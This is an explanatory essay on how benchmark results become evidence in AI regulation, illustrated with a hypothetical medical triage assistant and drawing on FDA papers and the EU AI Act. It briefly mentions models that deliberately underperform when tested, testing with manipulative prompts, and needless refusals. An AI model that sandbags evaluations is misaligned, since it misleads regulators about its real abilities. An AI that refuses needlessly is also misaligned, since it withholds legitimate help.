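# Benchmark results as evidence in the regulatory validation of AI systems: expert judgement and calibration

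## How a test score becomes evidence for a regulator

A benchmark is a fixed, reusable set of test items with a scoring rule. Researchers and companies use benchmarks to measure AI systems and compare them at one point in time. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) divides a benchmark into four parts: a problem that specifies what the system must predict, a standard dataset split into training and evaluation portions, a metric, and a public leaderboard. In MNIST, a well-known early benchmark, the system must identify handwritten digits in small greyscale images. The best methods now get about 99.87% right, and researchers regard the benchmark as solved.

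The benchmark format spread because of DARPA, the US defence research agency. In the 1960s it funded researchers who promised machine vision and translation within months or years and fell far short. By the late 1980s it had researchers work on shared, concrete problems and scored them on data they had not seen. The scores were meant to show DARPA officials whether its funding was producing progress, not whether a product was safe to sell to the public.

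In regulatory validation, a regulator, or a body acting for it, decides whether evidence shows that a system is fit for a stated use. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of the voluntary guidance on AI risk from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), follows an international quality standard in defining validation as confirmation, by objective evidence, that a system meets the requirements of a specific intended use. It defines reliability as the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. A benchmark score comes from a single test, so it doesn't show how long the performance will last or under what other conditions it will hold.

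Several kinds of organisation do this work. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical devices. In *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a 2026 discussion paper with no force as guidance or policy, it asks how it should evaluate devices built on generative AI. In the European Union, many devices are checked before sale by notified bodies, which are organisations designated by national authorities. External auditors are newer to AI. Six large developers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, agreed in December 2026 to hire one by the end of the month, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, though Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (2026), describes the underlying pact as self-regulation. Companies also have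 their own validators, who check systems before release and purchased products before the company adopts them. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) is intended for technical staff at developers, deployers and outside evaluators. A regulator will therefore often be judging numbers that someone else produced.

### A triage assistant with 950 correct answers

Suppose a company has built a medical triage assistant, a chat program that takes a description of symptoms and advises how urgently to seek care. It gives the correct advice in 950 of the 1,000 written cases in a benchmark. The company asks a regulator for permission to sell it to patients.

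Before anyone can weigh the 95% score, the company has to state the context of use, meaning the task, users, population and setting its claim covers. For example, it has to say whether the system is for adults only or also for children, and whether a nurse sees the advice first. The same score can be good evidence for one use and poor evidence for another. Exams for clinicians have the same problem. *Advancing the assessment of clinical reasoning across the health professions* warns that evidence of validity does not "travel" with a test. Results showing that an exam is suitable for deciding whether medical students pass a paediatrics placement would not justify using it to license paediatric residents for independent practice.

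The same field supplies a scheme for getting from a score to a decision. Cook and Hatala (2016), in *Validation of educational assessments*, set out four inferences that the measurement theorist Michael Kane identified in any assessment. An examiner infers from a performance to a score, from the score to performance across the whole test domain, from there to performance in real life, and finally to a decision. For the triage assistant it helps to split the decision in two, because a product can do well on average and still fail rarely and badly. The regulator then needs five claims to be true:

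1. The answers marked correct are right.
2. The 1,000 cases represent the task of triage.
3. The result holds for real patients in the settings where they will use the product.
4. Dangerous errors are rare enough.
5. The benefit of selling the product exceeds the harm.

Guidance on testing covers only part of the process by which a test score becomes evidence for a regulator. The best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, excludes the interpretation of results. Most of the process depends on expert judgement, and the judgement needed differs from claim to claim.

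### From the score to the decision

The assistant's 950 correct answers are correct relative to a reference standard, the set of answers (usually from experts) against which evaluators mark a system's outputs. Experts disagree, and some cases have more than one defensible answer. ImageNet, an influential image-recognition benchmark, gives each picture a single label, yet Freiesleben and Zezulka cite an estimate that about 20% of its pictures have several plausible ones. If only a tenth of the triage cases were like that, the marks on 100 cases, twice the number the assistant got wrong, would depend on who wrote the reference answers.

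The scoring rule is also a matter of judgement. In the ImageNet challenge, a system offers five guesses and scores if one matches the label. For a picture labelled "miniature schnauzer", the guesses "miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel, fan" earn full marks, while a list with two other breeds of schnauzer and an Irish terrier earns nothing. A triage benchmark that counts every wrong urgency level as one error has a similar flaw, because it gives the same weight to sending a patient with a cold to the emergency room and telling a patient with a heart attack to rest.

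Whether the cases represent triage is partly a statistical question. Write $f$ for the assistant, $x_i$ for a case, $y_i$ for the answer in the key, and let $\ell$ be 0 when the advice matches the key and 1 when it does not. The error on the evaluation set $D_e$ is

$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{|D_e|}\sum_{(x_i,y_i)\in D_e} \ell(f(x_i),y_i) = \frac{50}{1000} = 0.05.$$

The regulator wants the expected error, $R(f)=\mathbb{E}[\ell(f(X),Y)]$, which is the average error over the population from which the 1,000 test cases came. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026) similarly distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the given questions, from generalised accuracy, which is performance on the wider universe of similar questions. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions that together justify inferring the expected error from the test error. The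 test cases must be independent of the system, so it must not have been trained on them; they must be independent draws from one population; and there must be enough of them.

Statisticians can use error bars to account for the number of cases. The assumption that the cases are independent draws is harder to deal with because no one can test it directly. An expert who knows how the cases were collected has to say what population they came from. If they were adapted from examination textbooks, the 95% is an estimate for textbook cases.

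Even a careful attempt to sample from the same population can fail. Freiesleben and Zezulka report that when Recht and colleagues rebuilt ImageNet using the original method, models did roughly 11% to 14% worse on the new pictures, although their ranking stayed the same. A stable ranking is enough for researchers who want to know which method is better, but a regulator usually needs the absolute figure, because the application depends on how often patients will get bad advice.

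A written test case usually contains the findings that matter, whereas a real patient may leave out a medication that changes the answer. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, point out that success on cases with all the relevant findings does not establish competence in deciding what to ask. A difference between the cases used to test a system and those it meets in use is called distribution shift, and it can be hard to detect from the test data alone. Mukundan and colleagues cite a study of pneumonia detection from chest X-rays in which performance varied across hospitals, with evidence that the models could exploit hospital-specific information. NIST, in the playbook that accompanies its risk framework, advises evaluators to test in conditions close to those expected in use, document how the test setting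 differs from deployment, and consult people who know the context of use. People with that knowledge must then judge which of the documented differences matter.

Judging dangerous errors takes a different kind of expertise. A clinician must first decide which of the 50 mistakes could have hurt someone, because the total doesn't show how serious they were. All 50 might be needless trips to a clinic, or ten might be missed strokes. The test can also miss rare errors. If the assistant gives lethal advice once in 10,000 conversations, a test of 1,000 cases will most likely contain no example, while a service handling a million conversations a year would produce about 100. Statisticians can put an upper bound on the rate of failures that did not appear in a test, but someone still has to decide what rate is tolerable. NIST leaves metrics and thresholds to human judgement. Mukundan and colleagues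 hold that no universal accuracy threshold establishes validity. They would have the assessor justify the evidence required on the basis of how severe the errors are, how they fall across people, whether they are reversible, and what the alternatives are.

The last claim depends on those alternatives. An accurate test can still do more harm than good. Cook and Hatala give the example of the prostate-specific antigen test, which is highly reliable and strongly associated with prostate cancer. Doctors no longer widely recommend it for screening, because many men without cancer have raised levels, the follow-up biopsies are often unnecessary, and treating the cancers it finds often does not improve the outcome. It remains useful for following patients after treatment. The regulator has to compare the triage assistant with what patients would otherwise do, such as search the web, ring a nurse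 line or wait. It also has to ask whether the benefits and errors fall on different groups and whether frequent cautious advice would fill emergency rooms, and a benchmark contains almost no information on any of these questions.

### When sound studies do not join up

Freiesleben and Zezulka, following Kane, compare the inferences to the spans of a bridge, where one failing span can bring down the conclusion however solid the others are. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, adds that every span can be sound and the bridge still have a gap in it. He writes the point as

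$$\mathrm{Warr}(C_1)\wedge \mathrm{Warr}(C_2)\not\Rightarrow \mathrm{Warr}(C_2\circ C_1),$$

where $C_1$ and $C_2$ are inferences and Warr means that the evidence is sufficient for the declared use. Good evidence for each inference alone does not amount to good evidence for running one after the other.

To support selling its assistant to the public, the triage company might, for instance, present its 95% benchmark score together with a hospital study in which nurses reviewed the assistant's advice and very few patients came to harm. Both studies concern triage, but the benchmark tested the assistant alone on written cases, and the hospital study tested it with a nurse. No one has tested the assistant alone with patients at home. Reynolds requires two results to match in object, population, conditions, outcome and period before they can be combined, unless separate evidence justifies the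 link between them. He gives a real example from law, where vendors advertised research tools as free of hallucinations (invented content) because of how they had built them. A preregistered evaluation later found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries.

Reynolds concedes that Kane's framework already has room for such checks and claims only to make them systematic. He illustrates his procedure with a case that uses hypothetical results, so it is unclear how consistently real assessors would apply it. But he seems right about the practical difficulty. Developers hold some of the evidence and deployers hold the rest, so the regulator may be the first to see all of it.

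### Construct, internal and external validity

Measurement theory distinguishes three kinds of validity, and these inferences go wrong when one of them is lacking. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the property it is said to measure. It can be hard to establish because many properties of interest cannot be observed directly. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen et al., 2025) contrasts a criterion, such as accuracy on textbook linear algebra questions, with a construct, such as mathematical reasoning, which evaluators can assess only through proxies. Internal validity, as Mukundan and colleagues broadly define it, is the degree to which the evidence supports the claimed relationship within the setting studied. Elsewhere, the term usually concerns cause and effect. External validity is the degree to which a result holds for people, tasks and settings other than those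 tested.

Mukundan and colleagues use a hypothetical hiring system to show that all three kinds of validity problem can occur even when a system's predictions are accurate. The system predicts how long employees stay in a job, and an employer reads a low forecast as a sign of poor diligence and rejects the applicant. Construct validity fails because people also leave over working conditions or for better offers. Internal validity is in doubt if the system relies on educational pedigree, which may correlate with good ratings at work only because both reflect earlier advantages. External validity for the whole pool of applicants is unproven because the validation data cover only people the firm hired under its old process.

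They offer the detection of diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage caused by diabetes, as an example of well-founded construct validity. The disease has a clinical definition and is visible in photographs of the eye. In 2016, Gulshan and colleagues found that an algorithm identified cases needing referral with high sensitivity and specificity (it caught most true cases and raised few false alarms), measured against a standard set by ophthalmologists. This result supports a claim about detecting the disease in photographs. Using the system to guide referrals in a particular clinic would require further evidence, for example on the clinic's image quality and patients.

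The triage benchmark is weaker evidence. It might measure skill at reading tidy case descriptions instead of skill at triage (a problem of construct validity), or phrases such as "crushing chest pain" might appear only in the emergencies, so that the program could score well by spotting them (a problem of internal validity). Adding more cases written in the same way would fix neither problem.

### Calibration

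Experts who fill these gaps often state their judgement as a probability. The usual check on it is calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Suppose a doctor advising the regulator has made 190 forecasts, each giving the probability that a patient will need hospital care within a week.

| Stated probability | Forecasts | Patients who needed hospital care | Observed frequency |
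|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| 50% | 40 | 20 | 50% |
| 90% | 50 | 35 | 70% |

The expert's 10% and 50% forecasts are well calibrated, but her 90% forecasts are overconfident, so a regulator who knew her record would discount her near-certain forecasts. Calibration can only be measured over many forecasts. If she gives a 5% chance that the triage assistant will cause serious harm in its first year, the regulator will learn little from that year about whether 5% was a good estimate, and will have to rely on her record on other questions.

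An AI system can also state probabilities. The triage assistant might attach "90% sure" to its advice, and evaluators can draw up the same table for it, using far more data than any doctor could supply. But good calibration alone does not make these probabilities useful. An assistant that attached "95% sure" to all 1,000 answers would be perfectly calibrated on this benchmark, but its confidence would not help anyone find the 50 mistakes.

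Calibration also has a looser sense, which involves no table of frequencies. A public claim about reliability is calibrated in this sense if its wording is as strong as the evidence justifies and no stronger. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) applies an explicit rule of this kind to research on whether AI systems might escape human control. It scores the evidence on construct validity, external validity and content validity (whether a test covers the important aspects of the property). If most of the scores are reasonable, the claim counts as highly plausible or highly implausible, depending on which way the evidence points. But a single score of "insufficient" makes the claim speculative, however good the others are. Under that rule, "the assistant answered 95% of these written cases correctly" could stand as it is, but "the assistant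 is safe for patients to use at home" would be speculative, because the company has not yet tested it with any patients.

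## What regulators ask of benchmark evidence

The United States has no binding list of the evidence a company must submit for a generative AI product like the triage assistant. The closest thing is a discussion paper the FDA released on 18 August 2026, in which the agency asks the public 26 numbered questions. The paper is neither guidance nor policy. The FDA sets no expectations in it for the evidence in future applications, and leaves open whether it has the legal authority to do what it discusses.

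According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's alert, many in the industry had expected draft guidance, and formal policy may still be months or years away. The FDA similarly issued a discussion paper on AI devices in general in 2019 and its key guidance years later, and its decisions on individual products set the precedents in the meantime. It has already made one such decision on generative AI, clearing UpDoc in December 2025. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes UpDoc as a system in which a language model conducts the conversation, with a fixed protocol behind it and a clinician supervising. Innolitics is a consultancy that takes medical AI companies through FDA review, so it has a commercial interest in how demanding the review becomes, but its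 account of the discussion paper is detailed and often quotes the text.

### Two axes of risk

The FDA's scheme would first place each function of a device on a grid. One axis measures how independently the function acts. At the low end, it gives information, such as a patient's heart disease risk score, without directing anyone to act. Further along, it directs an action, for example by telling a patient to go to the emergency room. Beyond that, it acts itself, first under a clinician's supervision and, at the far end, with full autonomy. The other axis measures how much harm could result from relying on an incorrect output, from limited to severe.

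Innolitics reports examples from the FDA that show how the axes combine. Advice to use hydrocortisone on a poison ivy rash ranks low on the grid. Advice on whether to go to hospital with chest pain ranks high, as does advice on adjusting a background insulin dose, even though the device only advises in both cases. Among devices that act on their own, one that prescribed antibiotics for confirmed strep throat would rank below one that started clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

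According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA is also considering whether functions for patients carry more risk than functions for professionals, because patients may be less able to tell when an output is wrong. The agency raises a similar question about generalists and specialists. The law firm WSGR points out that even a function that only reports a measurement can be risky if none of its users can check the figure. A chat can also begin with general information and become more directive. The FDA would judge directiveness by substance, so adding "talk to your doctor" to an instruction would not make it count as less directive.

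The triage assistant would rank high because it directs an action, patients use it without a clinician, and a missed heart attack can kill. The company could not make it safe by having it send everyone to the emergency room, because the FDA also counts needless escalation as a harm.

*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) compares the grid to ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, which combines the probability of a harm with its severity. In Lenz's reading, the independence axis represents probability, because an incorrect output is more likely to cause harm when nobody oversees it. But independence only affects how likely an error is to reach the patient. The probability of harm also depends on how often the device makes errors, which a benchmark is supposed to estimate.

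Companies can't yet use the grid to plan their testing. The FDA suggests that evidence could scale with risk, but Covington notes that the agency does not say how much evidence it might expect in each region of the grid, or how the grid relates to the three existing legal classes of device. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two axes but warns that, without objective criteria and worked examples, manufacturers may place similar devices differently. It also fears that sharp boundaries would tempt companies to design around a category line instead of reducing the risk. The Chamber is a business federation, and lighter requirements would suit many of its members, but its point about consistency would apply to a strict regime too.

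### Testing the finished device

The FDA uses "benchmarking" in much the usual sense, to mean testing on published, reusable datasets. WSGR notes that the FDA would also include tests that a company builds for its own device and intended use.

Most companies will build on a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that another firm has trained. The FDA would evaluate "the final user-facing device, as configured and intended to be deployed", not the foundation model alone. A high score for the underlying model on a public medical exam would therefore be weak evidence for the triage company's device. The company's instructions to the model, the documents the system retrieves, the filters on its answers and the screen layout can all change the advice a patient receives. The FDA has suggested a voluntary master file in which a developer could confidentially describe its model's architecture,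 training data and known failures in healthcare. Companies could refer to the file in their applications, but they would still have to validate their own devices.

The FDA groups what it would test into ten elements and would choose among them based on the device's use and risk. The tenth element applies only to agentic devices, which plan and carry out multi-step tasks.

| Group | Element | What evaluators would examine |
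|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising emergencies and escalating | Time taken to escalate as a case develops; false reassurance; escalating too often or too seldom |
| Safety | Staying within scope | Hostile or manipulative prompts; drift over a long conversation; needless refusals |
| Safety | Calibration, uncertainty and deferral to clinicians | False confidence, especially where information is contested or out of date |
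| Clinical proficiency | Knowledge and fidelity to the task | Current guidelines, contraindications, drug interactions, special populations |
| Clinical proficiency | Gathering and analysing information | Follow-up questions; completeness of the possible diagnoses; settling on one too early |
| Clinical proficiency | Quantities and measurements | Doses adjusted for weight or kidney function; unit conversions; implausible values |
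| Clinical proficiency | Communication | Suitability for the patient's health literacy; empathy; coercive language; over-reliance by users |
| Generalisability | Robustness and reproducibility | Repeated runs, paraphrases, reordered inputs, long conversations |
| Generalisability | Performance across subgroups | Demographic groups, dialects, accents, levels of literacy |
| Agentic | Agentic competencies | Planning within safe limits; noticing tool errors; human checkpoints before irreversible steps |

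A single accuracy figure like the triage company's 95% mostly measures clinical knowledge. It doesn't measure how well the system gathers information, and a single run can't show whether the advice would change if the patient phrased the complaint differently.

The element on calibration and deferral brings the device's uncertainty into the safety assessment. Suppose the assistant passes to a nurse every case in which its confidence is below 90%, and that 200 of the 1,000 benchmark cases fall below that line. If those 200 contain 40 of the 50 mistakes, only 10 remain among the 800 cases the assistant handles alone, an error rate of 1.25%. If its confidence is unrelated to whether it is right, the nurse will receive about 10 of the mistakes, and the error rate among the other 800 will still be about 5%. The company's accuracy figure is the same in both situations. Too much deferral is also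 a problem, since an assistant that passed every case to a nurse would make no mistakes alone but would be useless. The FDA would count needless refusals as failures under the element on scope.

The agency also suggests that companies running these tests fix the methods and passing criteria beforehand, mark answers with rubrics based on clinical guidelines or validated by experts, and use adjudicators independent of both the company and the model's developer. The FDA acknowledges that public benchmark items may have leaked into a model's training data, that scores may have bunched near the top, and that the cases may not represent patients. One remedy it raises is for qualified third parties to keep test sets that developers cannot see. Companies could also test on synthetic data and simulated patients, which are cheap and standardised, but the FDA asks how companies should account for their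 differences from real data and patients.

### Five approaches to clinical confirmation

The FDA accepts that benchmarking may not fully establish how a device will perform in real clinical use. It is therefore considering a further stage, clinical confirmation, in which the company checks the configured device under real or representative conditions of clinical use. Innolitics lists five approaches to clinical confirmation, in order of increasing rigour and patient exposure.

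In a retrospective evaluation, the company runs the device on inputs from real patients and adds synthetic cases where real ones are scarce. The triage company could use old messages to a nurse line, which would be incomplete and muddled in ways that its benchmark is not. But the record is fixed, so the patient can't answer if the assistant asks something that the nurse never asked.

In a shadow deployment, the device runs alongside a live service and records its advice without affecting anyone's care. This would expose the triage assistant to cases as they arrive, in their true proportions. It would not show what patients do with the advice, because no patient sees it.

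Medical schools have long used standardised patients, who are actors trained to present a case, in examinations. They can answer follow-up questions, so they suit a test of how well a device gathers information. However, the results will depend on how well their scripts represent real callers.

In clinician adjudication, clinicians judge the device's output on real cases, blinded or unblinded. They can recognise reasonable advice even when no answer key exists. For the triage assistant, they would judge whether the advice was sound, not whether the patient understood it, followed it and recovered.

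A prospective study enrols patients and follows them as they use the device, sometimes with random assignment to the device or a comparison group. It is the most expensive of the five approaches and the only one in which researchers can observe a real patient acting on the advice. The FDA says it might not require such a study in every case, and it has asked how companies should choose and justify an approach. The Chamber would like examples of when a shadow deployment would be enough.

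The answer to that question could decide whether the triage company's product is viable. The company's weakest claim is about patients alone at home. If the FDA let the company stop at shadow deployment, the evidence would cover the quality of the assistant's advice on real messages, but reviewers would have to judge for themselves how patients would respond to it.

Lenz considers the methods reasonable and notes that all of them have precedents with other kinds of device. She doubts that the new vocabulary helps. Benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially what device engineers already call verification (checking that a product meets its specification) and validation. A manufacturer whose product has both generative and conventional functions may have to document its tests in both sets of terms.

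### What to compare an open-ended answer with

For outputs with no single correct answer, the FDA suggests comparing the device with a clinical reference standard where one exists, a panel of qualified clinicians whose consensus reflects the standard of care, or the performance of a median clinician in practice. It also asks whether evaluators should sometimes compare a device with the care patients would get without it, which might be a clinician's unaided judgement, a long wait for a specialist or no care.

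The choice of standard can determine whether a device passes. Suppose the triage assistant advises 200 real patients and its advice matches the consensus of an expert panel in 176 cases, or 88%. If the standard is the panel, every disagreement counts as an error, and the regulator still has to decide whether 88% is enough. If the standard is the median clinician, the company must have ordinary clinicians assess the same 200 cases. If the median clinician matches the panel 85% of the time, that becomes the threshold, and the assistant slightly exceeds it. Patients deciding for themselves might match the panel 65% of the time, and the assistant would look excellent compared with them.

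Each standard of comparison has a drawback. A panel that can confer without time pressure may set a standard that no working clinic meets. If the standard is the median clinician, a device can meet it while repeating the mistakes that clinicians commonly make. Comparison with no care suits a place where patients have no alternative, but would overstate the same product's benefit in a city with a free nurse line.

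WSGR notes that the FDA may also evaluate the clinician and the device together, depending on the intended use. The assistant's own score does not measure how its advice affects a nurse's decisions. A nurse who reviews the advice might correct most of the assistant's 24 departures from the panel, or she might defer to it and abandon some correct judgements of her own.

### Whether clinician-style tests suit software

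The FDA calls its overall scheme "competency-based" and says it was inspired "at a high level" by how clinicians are evaluated and credentialed. Doctors sit examinations, practise under supervision and face periodic reassessment. For a device, the counterparts would be benchmarking, clinical confirmation and monitoring after sale.

The agency received more than 500 comments with widely varying advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*, a report from a society of regulatory professionals. The commenters disagreed partly about this analogy with clinicians.

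The main argument for it is that a generative device may have too many possible inputs and outputs to test, which MedTech Dive reports the FDA believes. According to Innolitics, the agency points out that medical boards don't test doctors on every situation they might meet, but sample their abilities and then watch them at work. Innolitics, which said it would file its own comment, sees another advantage in shared benchmarks. If every company used the same exam, reviewers could compare scores across applications, which they cannot do when each company writes its own test. The FDA also cites academic proposals to regulate clinical AI in similar ways, including a licensing framework by Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel.

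In its comment of 19 October, the Chamber argues against "generalized competency". It wants evaluators to test a device on the specific tasks it is meant to perform, such as collecting relevant information, identifying treatment options or recognising when a case has become urgent. They would then report where the device is reliable, where it is not, what remains uncertain and which safeguards it needs. The Chamber believes this would give a meaningful assessment without implying that software has human-like or general competence.

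Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts question the FDA's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties and expect confusion among regulators. In the United States, state boards license doctors while the FDA regulates products, and a credential for software would not fit neatly under either. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that provider groups want technology companies to answer for safety and performance, on the ground that the makers are best placed to evaluate their tools. Unlike a doctor, a device that passes an exam does not become personally accountable for later mistakes.

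The debate over whether generative AI needs new methods began before the discussion paper. *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reports that after the FDA's advisory meeting in November 2024, the device industry lobby group AdvaMed argued that the agency's existing powers before and after a device goes on sale were sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wanted the agency to update its regulatory pathways.

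The FDA and the Chamber are closer on what to test than the word "competency" suggests. The agency would pick elements to suit each device's intended use, and the Chamber's list of tasks overlaps heavily with the elements on gathering information and escalating emergencies. They differ over what the company may claim if its device passes. "Competent at triage" covers complaints that nobody tested, unlike the narrower claim "recognised these emergencies under these conditions".

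The analogy between testing doctors and testing software is weakest on this point. Examiners can infer a good deal about a doctor from a sample of questions, because someone who can diagnose a heart attack from one description can usually do so from a differently worded one. They can't assume this of software. The FDA seems aware of the problem, since its robustness element would have evaluators repeat, paraphrase and reorder the same questions, which no medical board does to its candidates. The agency is right that anyone testing an open-ended device has to sample. But the Chamber has the better case on how to word claims, because a claim tied to the tested tasks and conditions is easier to check and harder to overstate.

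### The FDA's draft for drug submissions

A different part of the FDA had already set out a more orderly way of linking evidence to a decision. Its January 2025 draft guidance, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making for Drug and Biological Products*, covers AI models that drug companies use to produce evidence about the safety, effectiveness or quality of a medicine, rather than AI that is itself the product on sale. The draft is not binding, but unlike the discussion paper, it states what the agency proposes to recommend.

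The framework has seven steps. The company states the question it wants the model to help answer, defines the model's context of use, and assesses the risk. It then plans how to establish the model's credibility, meaning justified trust in its performance for a particular use. Finally, it carries out the plan, documents the results and any departures from the plan, and determines whether the model is adequate for that context.

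Model risk depends on model influence, which is the weight of the model's output relative to the other evidence bearing on the question, and decision consequence, which is the significance of the harm if the decision is wrong. In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, a drug can cause a life-threatening reaction, and a company wants a model to decide which trial participants can go home after a dose instead of staying under observation. The risk is high because the model alone would make the decision and an error could kill someone. In another example, a model checks whether vials contain the right volume of an injectable drug. Mistakes could still be serious, but the manufacturer also independently measures a sample from every batch, which reduces the model's influence and therefore the risk.

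Covington calls this matrix conceptually similar to the grid for devices, but a drug company can lower the risk by adding independent evidence, which reduces the model's influence. On the device grid, the risk falls if the device does less by itself or if mistakes matter less. Applying the drug framework to the triage assistant would mean asking what else comes between its advice and the patient's decision, and usually nothing does when the patient is alone at home.

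The drug draft is also more explicit about what a company can do if a model's credibility falls short of what its risk requires. The company can add other evidence so that less depends on the model, test it more rigorously or develop it on more data, introduce controls, change the modelling approach, or narrow or abandon the proposed use. The draft sets no pass marks, and the FDA leaves adequacy for the company and the agency to settle case by case. It recommends reporting performance measures with their uncertainty, on test data independent of the development data.

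### Where benchmarks enter European law

The EU's AI Act, unlike either American text, is binding legislation. Under the Act, benchmarks help to show that high-risk systems perform well enough. They also have a separate role in helping to identify the most capable general-purpose models, whose developers must take extra precautions.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Providers must state the levels of accuracy and the metrics in the instructions for use. The article also requires the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, in cooperation with bodies such as metrology and benchmarking authorities. Under the article, benchmarks are therefore largely instruments that still have to be built. Article 9 requires providers to test against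 metrics and probabilistic thresholds that they have defined beforehand and that suit the system's purpose.

An AI system can be high-risk under the EU AI Act in two ways. According to the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex I* (2026), Article 6(1) concerns AI that is itself a product, or a safety component of one, under the EU product laws listed in Annex I. Those laws include the medical devices regulation, and AI covered by that regulation is high-risk if the device also needs an outside conformity check. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including emergency healthcare patient triage. The company's assistant could plausibly be high-risk in either way.

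Article 15 and the other main high-risk duties were originally due to apply from August 2026, but the technical standards that would give them detail were late. Amendments known as the digital omnibus moved the start to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I. As of December 2026, no provider has to satisfy Article 15. The medical devices regulation already applies, and it requires manufacturers to support their claims with clinical evidence whether or not a product contains AI.

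The duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, with an extra two years for models already on the market. The Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. The heaviest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". A model is in this group if it has high-impact capabilities, which the Act presumes if its training used more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations. The Commission can also designate a model using the criteria in Annex XIII, which include its size, training data, number of users, and benchmarks and evaluations of capabilities such as autonomy and the ability to learn new tasks.

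The triage company wants a high score because it supports permission to sell its medical device. The developer of a general-purpose model might prefer a low score, because strong results can bring more duties and a low score on a test of dangerous abilities is reassuring. The greater danger with a general-purpose model is that a test understates its ability, whereas the worry with a medical device is that a test overstates it.

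Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. This includes adversarial testing, in which evaluators try to provoke harmful behaviour. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives more detail on how to meet these requirements. The code is voluntary, but a provider that does not follow it must show compliance by other adequate means. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta declined.

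In the Code's safety and security chapter, benchmarks are one of several evaluation methods, along with question sets, red-teaming (simulated attacks), simulations and human uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task. Signatories commit to making their evaluations internally valid, externally valid and reproducible. To avoid scores that are too low, evaluators must try to draw out the model's full abilities, matching the skill and resources of the people likely to misuse it. They must also allow for the possibility that the model deliberately underperforms when tested.

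The signatory must then use the results to estimate the probability and severity of harm, which it may express in numbers, categories or words. It defines tiers of risk, at least partly by capabilities, and decides which tiers are acceptable after leaving a safety margin for the limits of its tests. The Code covers this reasoning in detail but leaves the choice of tiers and the size of the margin to the signatory.

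### Thresholds, sample sizes and conflicting results

Several of these texts call for criteria fixed in advance, but none supplies the numbers. Fixing a criterion beforehand prevents a company from choosing a pass mark after seeing the score, but it doesn't make the pass mark a good one. The triage company could declare in January that 90% would be acceptable, score 95% in March, and have followed the procedure without anyone asking whether patients can tolerate one bad answer in ten. Lenz raises a more basic problem. Engineers normally derive acceptance criteria from design inputs, the written requirements for what a device must do, but the FDA does not discuss how to write those requirements for a device whose outputs vary and which may change continuously. She suggests that this question should have come before any discussion of risk and assessment.

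Regulators also leave sample sizes open. The FDA concedes that some confirmation studies may not be large enough to measure effectiveness in the traditional way, and asks the public how it should set endpoints and numbers of patients. The Code calls for samples large enough for sound conclusions but gives no figure, and one figure would be unlikely to suit every purpose. A study of 300 patients might show that most of the triage assistant's advice is acceptable, but if only four of them were having a heart attack, it would show almost nothing about how often the assistant misses heart attacks, which is the error that matters most. NIST's statistical guidance can help an evaluator calculate how precise an estimate is, but someone still has to decide how precise it needs to be and which failures to count separately.

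Results can also conflict. For example, the assistant might pass its benchmark for recognising emergencies, then in a shadow deployment advise 30% of callers to go to the emergency room when the nurses on duty send 15%. The assistant may be overcautious with messy real messages, or the nurses may be missing cases. Clinicians could review the disputed calls to help explain the difference, but their verdict would depend on the comparator they used. Results can also conflict across the FDA's ten elements. A device might do well on nine but poorly for patients with limited literacy, and the agency has proposed no formula for weighing one element against another.

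The drug draft comes closest to a method because it sets out what a company can do when its evidence does not support the intended use. The triage company could run a larger study, or narrow its claim and offer the assistant to nurse lines, where a professional would see the advice before any patient did.

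## What a score can establish statistically

The triage company's 95% is an estimate. Another 1,000 cases drawn in the same way would probably have given a slightly different figure. Evaluators often leave this out: according to *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing evaluations, researchers have largely treated scores as exact measurements and reported them without error bars. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger, unseen "super-population" of questions. If each case scores 1 or 0, the standard error, which is the typical distance between the score and the super-population average, is

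$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{\bar s(1-\bar s)}{n}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.95\times 0.05}{1000}}\approx 0.0069.$$

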